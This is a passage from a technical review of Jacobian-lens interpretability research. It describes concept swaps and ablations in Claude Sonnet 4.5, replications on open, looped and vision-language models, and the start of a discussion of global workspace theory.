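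Swapping in the vector for 63 produced 70 when it replaced 42, and 133 when it replaced 21. If the vector worked by inserting an associated answer, both swaps should have pushed the model toward the same answer. The model instead applied the remaining steps to 63 in each case, which is strong evidence that it uses these vectors as values to calculate with.

These swaps show that J-lens vectors for numbers can carry a calculation in at least some cases, so we can't conclude from the 48 failures with number words that the model always handles numbers outside the J-space.

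Much of this calculation still takes place outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the output in the graph flows through the remainder nodes. In the first addition, only the result, 21, is visible. Its node receives some input from a node for "seventeen" and from the remainder at that position, but none from the 4. Since swapping 4 or 17 does almost nothing, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model adds these numbers outside the J-space. But the swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, so they could also have come too late to affect an addition that begins earlier.

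The last addition is partly visible. The node for 49 receives input from 42 and, strongly in the late layers, from the remainder at the position of the 7. The 7 has no node, but swapping its coordinates has some effect, so the J-space seems to contain part of the model's information about it. The model may have merged "+ 7" into one operation, as it did with "× 2". The J-lens can show doubling because "doubled" is a token, but no single token means "add seven".

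## What ablation shows about reasoning

A swap shows that one concept affects one answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a model's reasoning depends on such concepts by removing the most active ones from Sonnet 4.5, regardless of what they were, and measuring which tasks it could still do. If the J-space carries the hidden steps of reasoning, the edited model should fail at questions that need those steps but still do most other tasks.

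### Removing the ten most active vectors

The ablation covers every token position and a chosen band of layers. At each position and layer, it works like this:

1. Find the ten J-lens vectors that are most active in the residual stream.
2. Spare any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run.
3. Remove the activation's projection onto the other vectors and let the model continue.

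On the spider prompt, this should remove "spider" but leave "8".

The second step is there because a J-lens vector, by definition, tends to make the model say its word. Removing "8" just before the model answers 8 would directly lower the score of "8", so a wrong answer would not be evidence of a hidden step. Wang and Reid (2026) measured this effect in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* by removing one direction at a time on 36 prompts that Qwen3.6-27B had answered correctly. The model still answered 53% of them correctly without the direction for the answer, 72% without the direction for the concept the prompt asked about, and all of them without the direction for an unrelated word.

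The procedure spares the ten most likely next tokens, so if "spider" is among them, it stays in place and the model may still use it to answer correctly. The procedure can also remove words that the model plans to write several tokens later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, because the rule protects only candidates for the next token. An ablated model may therefore write a bad poem because it lost its planned words rather than its reasoning.

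Because J-lens vectors overlap, the result of removing them one at a time depends on the order. In the earlier example, "spider" is (1, 0), "web" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Removing the projection onto "spider" leaves (0, 0.8), and then removing the projection of that onto "web" leaves about (−0.38, 0.29). The opposite order leaves (0, −0.96). One-by-one removal can also leave a negative amount of a concept, as the first order does with "spider", and this might act as evidence against the concept.

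The alternative is to remove the span of the vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In the example, this leaves (0, 0), whatever the order. Gurnee and colleagues describe zeroing the projection onto each of the vectors, and only removing the span achieves that for all of them at once. But this also removes unselected concepts that lie in the span. If "silk" is (0.8, 0.6), it disappears too because it lies in the same plane as "spider" and "web". Ten vectors span only a small part of a real residual stream, but closely related concepts are the most likely to be lost with them.

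### Two-hop questions and ordinary text

Gurnee and colleagues tested light, medium and heavy ablation, which differ in how many layers they cover. They first tried it on their 50 two-hop questions, which the unedited model answers almost perfectly. Accuracy fell significantly, to near zero under heavy ablation.

They then applied the ablation to documents similar to a model's pretraining data and checked how often the most likely next token stayed the same. At most positions, it changed the model's predictions much less than on the two-hop questions.

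On its own, this difference isn't surprising. Many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from the few words before them, so a model could still get them right after a good deal of damage. But a two-hop question has a single answer, and one missing step is enough to make the model get it wrong.

To check whether removing any directions would cause the same harm, the researchers also removed random directions over the medium range of layers. The comparison is fair only if the two edits are about equally large. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, ten random directions contain on average 10/4,096, or about 0.24%, of an activation's squared length. The ten most active J-lens vectors contain more because the procedure selects them for being active, so the random edit is much smaller unless researchers scale it up. Gurnee and colleagues did match the sizes in a separate experiment, which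 found that ablation makes the model describe experiences in flatter, more mechanical language.

The kinds of predictions that changed are more informative. In the published examples, the right continuation depended on something the model had to infer from the wider context:

- what a medical paper was about
- which period of history a quoted speech belonged to
- which country the botanist behind a species name came from
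- whether a passage about an imaging technique was concerned with diagnosis or with physics

The removed vectors often corresponded to the inferred fact or something close to it. After ablation, the model still wrote fluently but chose a generic word instead of one specific to the passage. If ablation had damaged the model more generally, it would more likely have made errors of all kinds, including grammatical ones. These examples were selected, so they don't show what share of the changed predictions follow this pattern.

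### The fourteen tasks

The researchers ran the ablated model on fourteen tasks and compared its scores with those of the unedited Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (copying the answer to a question out of a passage), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English), sentiment classification, finding the odd one out |
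| Falls well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions), completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarization, writing sonnets |
| Does much less harm with written steps than without | GSM8K (school math problems), in two versions |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without its J-space, the model can still parse a text, classify it and find information in it, but loses the ability to form an abstract representation of the context and use it to produce something new.

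However, in all five tasks that survive, the model also chooses from a few options or copies words already in its context, whereas in the seven that collapse, it has to come up with the answer itself. The ablation spares the ten most likely next tokens, which may help the first group more. On an MMLU question, those tokens probably include all the letters A to D, so the ablation doesn't remove them. A summary or a sonnet depends on many words that the model will write only later, and the ablation can remove those.

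Ablation also affects tests of factual recall differently. Performance survives on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, but collapses on TriviaQA. One explanation is that trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, which makes them similar to two-hop questions. Another is that recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than producing it. Running the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help distinguish these explanations.

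Output length can't explain the whole pattern. A small error rate per token adds up over a sonnet, but performance also collapses on analogies and two-hop questions, which need only a word or two. Performance on GSM8K drops relatively little when the model writes out its steps, even though those solutions are long.

### Why written steps help

In one version of GSM8K the model writes out its working, and in the other it must answer the same problems immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think writing out the working lets the model put intermediate results in the text that it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space.

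To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, a model has to hold 21 and then 42 in its activations. If the ablation removes 21 before the model has doubled it, the calculation fails. A model that shows its working writes "21" as a token that later positions can look up through attention, and each step requires only one simple operation.

Unedited models also do better when they write out the steps, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports for two-hop questions, so ablation seems to widen an existing gap between performance with and without written steps.

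Part of the gap between written steps and direct answers may come from the ablation procedure. When a model is about to write "21", that number is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves it in place. When the model answers directly, 21 is a hidden step, and the ablation can remove it unless it is also a likely output. The model would therefore do better with written steps even if it relied on the J-space equally in both cases during the calculation. One could measure this effect by giving the model the same written steps and ablating only the positions where it reads them, not those where it produces them.

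### One fact, several tasks

MMLU and sonnets differ in too many ways for a clear comparison, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran experiments in which the model needs the same information throughout and only the task changes. Two of these experiments use swaps rather than ablation.

The first extends the experiment with Spanish passages. The researchers used four kinds of task and eight passages whose language was clear from the text but never named. At the question's tokens, they swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language.

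| Task | Example | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Use the language to find something else | The word for "hello": "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | "Yes", after the researchers inserted a French sentence | "Yes" |

In the second kind of task, the answer for the country's currency before the euro likewise changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap on almost every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed. Yet the name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four kinds of task.

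This is better evidence for selectivity than the fourteen tasks, because the same swap worked in one task and failed in another. If the swap had been too weak or had missed the concept, "Hola" would not have become "Bonjour". But the researchers edited activations only at the question's positions, so the model could still take the language from the passage's original activations when continuing the text. The result shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the label "Spanish" at the question's positions. It doesn't show whether the continuation depends on that label at the passage's positions.

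The second experiment is about line length. When a text has line breaks at a regular width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line to predict the next break. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. They then swapped every number from 40 to 49 for the corresponding number from 60 to 69, at all positions.

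In the example shown, the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. An exact exchange would have given 66, so the edit brought the count within one of the right value. The first letter changed from F, for "forty-six", to S, which fits any number in the sixties. The model still broke the line in the same place.

The J-lens readouts also differed, with almost no numbers when the model only had to continue the text. Numbers appeared when it had to report the count, and at even more positions when it needed only the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that case. The model can evidently track line length in a form the J-lens doesn't read, and represent it as a number word when a question requires one.

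The evidence that line-breaking bypasses the J-space is mostly that the numbers are missing from the readout. The unchanged line break adds little, because if the activation contains neither "forty-six" nor "sixty-six", the swap has almost nothing to exchange and the line will break where it did before. In the language experiment, by contrast, "Spanish" was present in every task, so the swap had something to change.

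### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The third experiment removed a single J-lens vector. Each prompt implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The researchers then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the unedited model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to name a different one.

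Ablating the concept's vector late in the workspace layers, from 75% to 92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was instructed to name France or to avoid naming it. This is what one would expect if the vector there mostly represents a word the model is about to output. Ablating the vector early in the workspace layers, from 38% to 54% of the model's depth, hardly affected naming, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it.

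Some of this increase could come from how the items were selected. They all started with a low failure rate, so almost any disturbance would be more likely to raise it than lower it. To check this, the researchers applied an equally large edit along the vector of another concept from the same category, which had a significantly smaller effect.

This result is convincing because removing the early representation of "France" made the model output "France" more often, whereas damaging a model usually makes it less likely to produce a particular word. The increase makes sense if the model uses that representation to identify the word it must avoid.

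The experiment also shows why a task the model can still do after ablation may involve the concept. The model must represent France somewhere to name it, and it could still name it after losing the vector from a whole band of layers. Either another representation carried the information past those layers, or later layers recomputed it from "Louvre" and "croissants".

This test resembles one that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. Two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment suggested further tests of this kind. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a preliminary result from one of these tests. The model sees sequences of words in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example,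 a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing the longer sequences but not those in which the two words were adjacent.

That fits the idea that the J-space matters when a model has to carry information across a gap. However, longer sequences may be harder for other reasons, and any kind of damage often reduces performance more on harder tasks. An equally large edit outside the J-space would show whether that edit's effect also depends on the length of the gap.

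### Attempts on other models

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the method for small open models, reproduced several of the readouts and swaps but not the selective effect of ablation. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, removing the span of the most active J-lens vectors during generation did not make reasoning collapse. It sometimes improved the answers, because it stopped the model from writing rows of underscores like the blanks in an exam. Removing random directions did at least as much harm.

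On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the project removed a fixed set of 40 directions derived from the lens and compared this with removing a random set of the same size:

| Change in performance | Lens directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | −35.6% | −31.8% |
| Automatic tasks | −17.4% | −42.9% |

*JLence* counts this as a negative result because removing the lens directions hurt reasoning about as much as removing random directions did. But the table can also support the opposite conclusion, since removing the lens directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as it hurt automatic tasks, while removing random directions hurt automatic tasks more. If the lens directions had no special connection with reasoning, we would expect the relative harm to the two kinds of task to be similar for both edits.

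The evidence for both interpretations is weak. The procedure removed the same 40 directions at every position, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose new ones for each position. The directions may also be quite noisy. To save memory, the project recommends averaging the Jacobians for this model over only about 128 tokens of text, while the default recipe uses 128,000.

The language swap gave a clearer negative result. In *JLence*'s version, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer about the language but also made the model continue the passage in fluent French. *JLence* suggests that small models use these directions for almost everything and that only much larger ones use them selectively. That is possible, but differences in the edit's strength or the positions it covers could also explain the discrepancy.

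Wang and Reid tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. When they removed the span of the ten J-lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation, 64% of the previously correct answers survived, compared with 97% when they removed the span of ten vectors for random tokens. This supports the claim that the model uses the active directions, though the effect is much smaller than the near-total collapse on two-hop questions in Sonnet 4.5. The experiment included no automatic tasks for comparison, so it doesn't test whether reasoning depends on these directions more than other tasks do.

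### What a failure can mean

A model that fails after ablation may have lost a concept it needed, or it may fail because its activations are now unlike any it normally produces. On ordinary text, some concepts are nearly always active in the middle layers. The ablation removes the strongest ones at every position and at many successive layers, which gives the later layers input that training did not prepare them for.

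The pattern of failures is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because a badly disrupted model should also do worse on MMLU and CoLA. But tasks that depend on several steps in a row may be the most easily disrupted. Stronger ablation does cause general damage. In an experiment on descriptions of experience, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing more vectors, or removing them in later layers, tended to make Sonnet 4.5's responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5's responses became less coherent before their content changed in any other way. *J-Space* concludes that the selectivity is substantial but not absolute.

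A researcher could reduce this problem by replacing the concepts instead of deleting them, either by setting the ten coordinates to their average values or by copying in the active concepts from an unrelated text. The activation would then look more normal but still lack "spider". If two-hop accuracy fell just as far while MMLU scores stayed about the same, unfamiliar input would be a much less likely cause of the drop. Swaps already come closer to this because they replace one concept with another.

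### What survival can mean

If the model can still do a task after an ablation, the ablation may have left some of the concept behind. The J-lens vector only estimates the direction the model uses. In the earlier example, the model writes "spider" along (1, 0), but (1, −0.75) is the better vector for reading it. Removing the projection of (1, 0) onto that reading vector leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 units of "web". A later layer could still use this weaker trace of a related concept to arrive at eight legs.

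The procedure also removes at most ten vectors, while about 25 are typically active at once in the workspace layers. It can select a concept that has no single-token name, such as "photosynthesis", only through fragments of the name.

A model may recompute a concept even after it has been completely removed. Wang and Reid also studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times in a row. When they removed a single concept during the second run, all 42 answers they had tested stayed correct, because the later runs recomputed the concept. When they removed ten directions during the same run, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. The model therefore needs something from its second run, although the first result alone would have suggested otherwise. An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat its layers, but its later layers can still attend to the earlier text, so a similar recovery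 is possible.

Success on a task after ablation is weaker evidence about how a model reasons than failure in a specific way. The high MMLU score shows that Sonnet 4.5 can answer these questions without its ten most active J-lens vectors, but it may still use those vectors when they are available.

### When is a task automatic?

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive ablation automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space. Under that definition, it is true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space whatever the experiments find. They acknowledge that it isn't always intuitive which tasks need the J-space, and that they can't predict this for an arbitrary task.

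The claim can be tested only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before they run the ablation. This is fairly easy in the language and line-length experiments. Continuing a Spanish text in Spanish is routine for a language model, while naming a Spanish author because the passage is in Spanish takes an extra step. It is harder with the fourteen tasks. Someone who hadn't seen the results might well have called translation automatic and MMLU, which includes questions on law and physics, a reasoning task.

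A cleaner design would keep the type of question and the form of the answer the same and change only the number of hidden steps. "The number of legs on a spider is" and "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" both end in 8, but only the second requires the model to identify the animal first. If the effect of ablation depends on the number of hidden steps, it should be larger on the second question, and larger still on one with three hops. The researchers would have to choose questions that the unedited model answers with similar confidence, because otherwise the model might fail on the longer ones just because they are harder.

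## Results on open, looped and vision-language models

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers have had to repeat the experiments on open models, most of them small. So far, they have reproduced the readouts more reliably than the edits.

### Readouts in ordinary transformers

Wang and Reid made the broadest comparison, using the standard recipe to fit a lens for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. They told the model to think of a sport and describe a big match without naming the sport. As it wrote about "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere", the J-lens at layer 42 gave "football" a probability of 0.54 and "soccer" 0.23. The logit lens gave mostly fragments and punctuation, all with probabilities near zero. In another test, the model was asked what the largest land animal eats. Related words that it never wrote in its answer, such as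 "food", appeared in the readouts at layers 24 to 48 but not below layer 20. Those layers start at about the same relative depth as the workspace layers in Sonnet 4.5.

One readout result differed from Claude's. When Qwen read a passage, the lens's top five tokens included the name of the passage's language whenever the task required it, and only then. In Sonnet 4.5, the name appeared about equally often whether or not the task required it, and only the effect of swapping it depended on the task.

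The J-lens also finds unstated intermediate steps early in Gemma 3 4B. Zahedi and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given US city, and it answered 25 of 46 questions correctly. On those 25, the right state entered the J-lens's top five, when read at the city's name, at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. No wrong state entered the J-lens's top five there. For 30 cities in other countries, the right country appeared at layer 15 with the J-lens and layer 24 with the logit lens.

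They then looked for answers readable before the model had written any reasoning. Gemma answered 400 questions step by step and got 258 right. For each correct answer, they checked whether a lens ranked it first at any layer and position before the first word of the reasoning.

| Type of question | Correct answers | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 92% | 89% |
| Two facts | 44 | 43% | 39% |
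| Several steps in a row | 73 | 63% | 53% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 5% | 7% |

Checking every layer and position gives a lens many chances to rank the right answer first by luck, but a plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types. For ordering puzzles, the wrong answer ranked first more often than the right one, so the model apparently needs the written steps to solve them. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the early answers, so we don't know whether the model uses them when it writes its conclusion.

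The J-lens had a smaller advantage in Minerva-7B, an Italian model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens on prompts where the model seems to know a fact but doesn't state it. In the middle layers, the J-lens alone recovered the fact on four prompts, and the logit lens alone on none. In the early layers, the counts were six for the J-lens alone and four for the logit lens alone, a difference that could easily be noise. From 64% of the model's depth onward, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts.

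There is less evidence on older and smaller models. The failed replication on GPT-2 tested next-token prediction, which the J-lens also does poorly in Claude, so it doesn't show whether the lens can find hidden concepts in GPT-2. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the Jacobians of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and three other open models, using 96 prompts that include encyclopedia articles, code and dialogue. For each model, it calculates how activations in the middle layer affect the last layer one token later, and averages the results. These averages describe what goes into a lens but don't test whether the models use its directions.

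Noise in the average may cause part of the difficulty. When Yan and colleagues kept only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians in Qwen3-8B, the lens found hidden concepts more often on most of their tests.

### Edits in ordinary transformers

In Qwen3.6-27B, swaps worked about as often as in Claude. Wang and Reid replaced the hidden step in 90 two-hop questions and got the new concept's answer in 47 (52%), compared with 54–70% for the Claude models. The unedited model answered only 57 of the 90 correctly, so some swaps may have failed because it lacked the necessary facts. They also repeated the experiment in which countries, months, animals and number words are swapped across several questions. The swap succeeded in 80 of 192 trials, compared with 76 in the original.

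Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials, but this result did not carry over to Qwen. When Wang and Reid injected 101 concepts into Qwen, none ranked higher than 173rd among its possible answers. "Lightning" rose from rank 10,533 without an injection to 189 with the strongest one, so the injection affected the output, but not enough for the model to output the word.

In Gemma 3 4B, how often swaps worked depended on the kind of concept. They changed the answer for most countries, but for only 45% of products when the model had to name the company, and for 1% of English words when it had to translate them into French. Copying the whole activation usually worked for translation, as it did for antonyms.

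Edits can also correct a wrong impression from the readouts. For US cities, the state usually became readable at the last word of the prompt in an earlier layer than the capital, as expected if the model works in two steps. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, which looks like a memorized link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name produced the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, so the model can get the capital from the country, though it may have a memorized link as well. The edit was strong, adding four times as much of the new country as it removed of the old one.

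Kawada and Kellis (2026) report a clearer negative result in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, where they studied when models accept a wrong answer from an outside source. For example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator gives 137. Models often accepted such answers even though they rejected them when asked to check. In one set of logic problems, they adopted 93–100% of the answers they had correctly judged invalid.

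To locate this decision, Kawada and Kellis split activations into a J-lens part and a remainder, and swapped each part between runs where the model accepted the supplied answer and runs where it didn't. In both a Llama and a Qwen model, swapping the J-lens part left the acceptance rate about the same, while swapping the remainder lowered it. The remainder holds most of the activation, so we would expect it to have a larger effect. The J-lens part's small effect is more informative, because it suggests that the model makes this decision outside the J-lens part. Some other decisions, such as Sonnet 4.5's choice between repeating and switching, do depend on J-lens vectors.

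Edits were also less useful than readouts in Minerva-7B. Removing the direction for a false answer made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the automatic method for judging the edits was unreliable. Eighteen of the 25 prompts used the same kind of framing, so the result may not apply to other framings.

These results give no evidence of a minimum model size for swaps. In a pilot with Gemma 3 1B, swapping the country changed the capital 90% of the time, more often than in the 4B model. Swaps may be less selective in small models, though. In the *JLence* project's tests, the language swap also affected how the model continued a passage, which didn't happen in Sonnet 4.5.

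### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, whereas an ordinary transformer runs them once. Each pass after the first starts from the activations of the previous pass. Looping gives the model more computation steps without adding parameters. It also raises the question of whether "Italy", once computed, stays in the activations from one pass to the next.

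Wang and Reid studied two looped models. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. It was trained to predict the next token from the activations at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it runs 16 times, and two closing layers. Each run of the core also receives the output of the opening layers. Huginn was trained only on its final prediction, and the number of core runs varied during training.

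To fit a J-lens, Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. A lens that measured effects on the final activation failed in both models. In Ouro, it gave punctuation throughout the first three loops. Over so many steps, the effect of a change depends heavily on the prompt, so the derivatives largely cancel when averaged. Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses, each measuring effects on the activation at the end of a particular loop or run.

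When Ouro processes the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop's readout from these lenses contains "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appears in the second loop and remains readable in the third and fourth. However, when Wang and Reid used an average Jacobian to map the second loop's activation onto the third, they could no longer recover "Italy", although both loops contained it. They concluded that each loop ends by converting its results into a form close to output tokens, from which the next loop builds the concept again.

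The swaps support this explanation. In the 192-trial experiment, swapping concepts in loops 2 to 4 succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they were swapped only in loop 2. When the loop-2 swap failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place. Swapping only in loop 4 succeeded in 25% of trials, probably because the original answer was too well established by then.

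Huginn keeps its concepts readable in a different way. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is readable by the second or third run of the core and stays readable until the end. Each lens can read only about two runs back from its target, so tracking the concept throughout takes several lenses. Edits have the same limit. Editing only the last stretch of runs worked exactly as well as editing all the stretches that Wang and Reid tried.

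The concept persists because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the input. When Wang and Reid removed the repeated input from the eighth run onward, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one run and soon reached chance level. When they instead replaced it with another prompt's input, the model gave that prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement began at the twelfth run.

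Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B are almost equally deep, but edits affect them very differently:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a thought the model is about to report (new item in top five) | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Injecting a new concept (model names it) | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Two-hop questions answered without an edit | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Two-hop swaps that succeed | 52% | 29% | 6% |
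| Swaps of one concept across several questions | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Correct answers that survive removal of the answer's direction | 53% | 19% | 0% |

Huginn's activations are closer to output tokens than Qwen's. Unembedding them directly gives the actual next token at 15–25% of positions at almost any depth, compared with at most 9% in layers 8 to 40 of Qwen. A likely reason is that Huginn's training made the same unembedding matrix work after different numbers of runs. This would explain why replacing a word that Huginn is about to output works so well, and why removing the answer's direction leaves no correct answers.

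Two-hop swaps have low success rates partly because Huginn can fail at two-hop questions even without an edit. When prompted for the currency that the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it output the euro, and Italy hardly appeared in its activations at any depth.

Of the three models, only Ouro named injected concepts, and it was also the only one trained to make predictions after every loop. Wang and Reid suggest that this training makes new content reportable. With only one model of each kind, the data can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of other differences between the models. Sonnet 4.5, which they regard as a standard transformer, also named injected concepts, so such training can't be necessary in general.

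Wang and Reid also gave the models long word lists and counted how many words were readable at once. The averages were 0.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Ouro and 1.8 for Huginn. They compare these with a figure of about 25 for Claude, but that figure counts active J-lens vectors, and the comparable figure for words is about six. When they used sparse decomposition instead of ranks, their averages rose to between 2 and 4.9, so the counts depend strongly on the reading method. The largest model had the lowest count by either method, which also makes it unlikely that the counts measure memory.

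Weak readouts in these particular models seem a more likely explanation for such low counts than Wang and Reid's, which is that the J-lens can't detect content that isn't currently affecting the next token. A lens matrix is the same for every prompt, so it can't treat a concept differently depending on whether the model is using it at that moment. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens did find "orange" while the model was copying a sentence about a painting.

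### Building directions for visual concepts

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An encoder turns image patches into vectors, and a small network called a connector converts these into inputs for a language model, the decoder. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to such models. They backpropagated from the decoder's final activations at text positions to the image patches to get a lens for the encoder. They also built a second lens for the decoder. Because image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, they averaged over image, text and formatting positions separately for this lens and weighted the three averages equally.

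Readouts from images need one more correction, because words such as "photo" and "image" score high for almost any picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Huang and Wang subtracted the average activation at the image tokens of 128 object photographs before applying the lens. This raised the share of photographs with the object's name among the top ten tokens from 0.8% to 69.5%.

The question also affects which objects are readable. For a picture of a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, asking about the left object makes "cup" more readable than "book" in the middle layers, and asking about the right object reverses the order. In many of the same layers, the color of the object asked about also becomes more readable, although neither question mentions color. On 100 photographs with three questions each, this effect was much weaker when a plain gray image replaced the photograph, so the wording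 of the questions can't explain most of it.

A picture of a bicycle doesn't contain the token "bicycle", so Huang and Wang expected the concept to be spread over more words than in text. They represent it with a set of J-lens vectors, which they choose in one of two ways:

- **Word forms.** They start with the name and add other spellings, inflections, synonyms and translations, such as "bike" and "bicycles". If a form takes several tokens, they can include its first token, such as "b".
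- **Greedy selection.** They subtract the average activation for other concepts from the activation for this one. They then add vectors one at a time to reconstruct the difference, much as in sparse decomposition.

For the Canadian flag, greedy selection chose "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple", which ranked only 116th in the readout but had the third-largest weight in the reconstruction. Greedy selection can represent a concept that has no single-token name because it doesn't need a name. The word-form method still depends on fragments, which in Claude were poor substitutes for longer names.

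*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares the J-lens vectors of separate language and vision models. The vectors roughly line up after a rotation, and the match extends to video models.

### Swapping visual concepts

A coordinate swap exchanges just two vectors, so Huang and Wang use a different edit for whole sets. They run the model on two images with the same question, for example the flags of Canada and Australia with a question about the country's capital. Let *h*ₛ be the activation from the Canadian run and *h*ₜ the matching one from the Australian run. If *P* is the projection onto the span of both countries' direction sets, the edited activation is

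*h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h*ₛ + *Ph*ₜ.

The edit replaces the part of the activation that lies in the span of the chosen directions with the corresponding part from the other run, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a coordinate swap with the two country names changed the answer to "Australia" when the question was which country the flag represents, but the answer stayed "Ottawa" when the question was about the capital. Replacing the part in the span of two greedy sets, with up to 25 directions per country, changed the capital answer to "Canberra".

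The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Across all flag pairs, greedy sets of five directions per country redirected nearly every capital answer, while the largest word-form sets, with about eight directions each, redirected fewer than half.

The same directions can work for several tasks. Huang and Wang tested 51 pairs of countries on questions about the country's name, three-letter code, capital, currency, continent, internet domain and calling code. The larger greedy sets redirected most answers, but redirected calling codes less reliably. In one example, replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the capital from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and calling code did not change to Tunisia's.

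The edit can also affect a chain of steps. In 40 questions, the model had to identify a country, then its capital, then a fact about the capital. Replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Replacing Denmark with Jamaica failed on a question about the capital's airport code, where the answer changed from CPH to Singapore's SIN instead of Kingston's KIN. Editing the capital's directions as well as the country's raised the success rate for every type of direction set.

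These edits are weaker evidence for hidden steps than the spider swap. The Australian run uses the same question, so its activations in later layers may already contain "Canberra". Huang and Wang exclude tokens for the answer when they choose directions, but the directions they choose may still overlap with the answer's direction and carry part of the answer. They also edit every decoder layer in these experiments, including the later ones. A stricter test would take the Australian component from a run with a different question, such as which continent the country is on, and check whether the model still answers "Canberra".

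They also tested how much the model depends on the country's directions. When a gray image replaced the flag, adding the flag run's component along up to 35 directions restored about 85% of the capital answers. Putting the gray image's component into the flag run disrupted only a small minority of answers. Only 15% of cases passed both tests. The component can supply enough information for the answer, but the model usually has another source for it. The possible leak of the answer also affects the first test.

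This dependence decreased with model size in all three families that Huang and Wang tested: Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion, and three sizes of DeepSeek-VL2. Yet edits with the larger direction sets generally redirected more answers in the bigger models. Bigger models may represent the country in more places, so removing one copy does little harm, while writing a new country into the activations still changes the answer.

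## The claim that these directions form a shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-lens directions do more than represent the unstated steps in answering particular questions. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people.

### The theory and the claim

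The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialized processors that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously, for example to recognize faces or maintain posture. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all these processors can read. Someone who consciously sees a spider can name it, count its legs or back away, because the systems for speech, reasoning and movement all have access to the same information. The workspace holds only a little at a time, so information competes to enter it.

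Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe this entry as abrupt. Brain activity caused by a barely visible stimulus either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself. They call the second outcome ignition.

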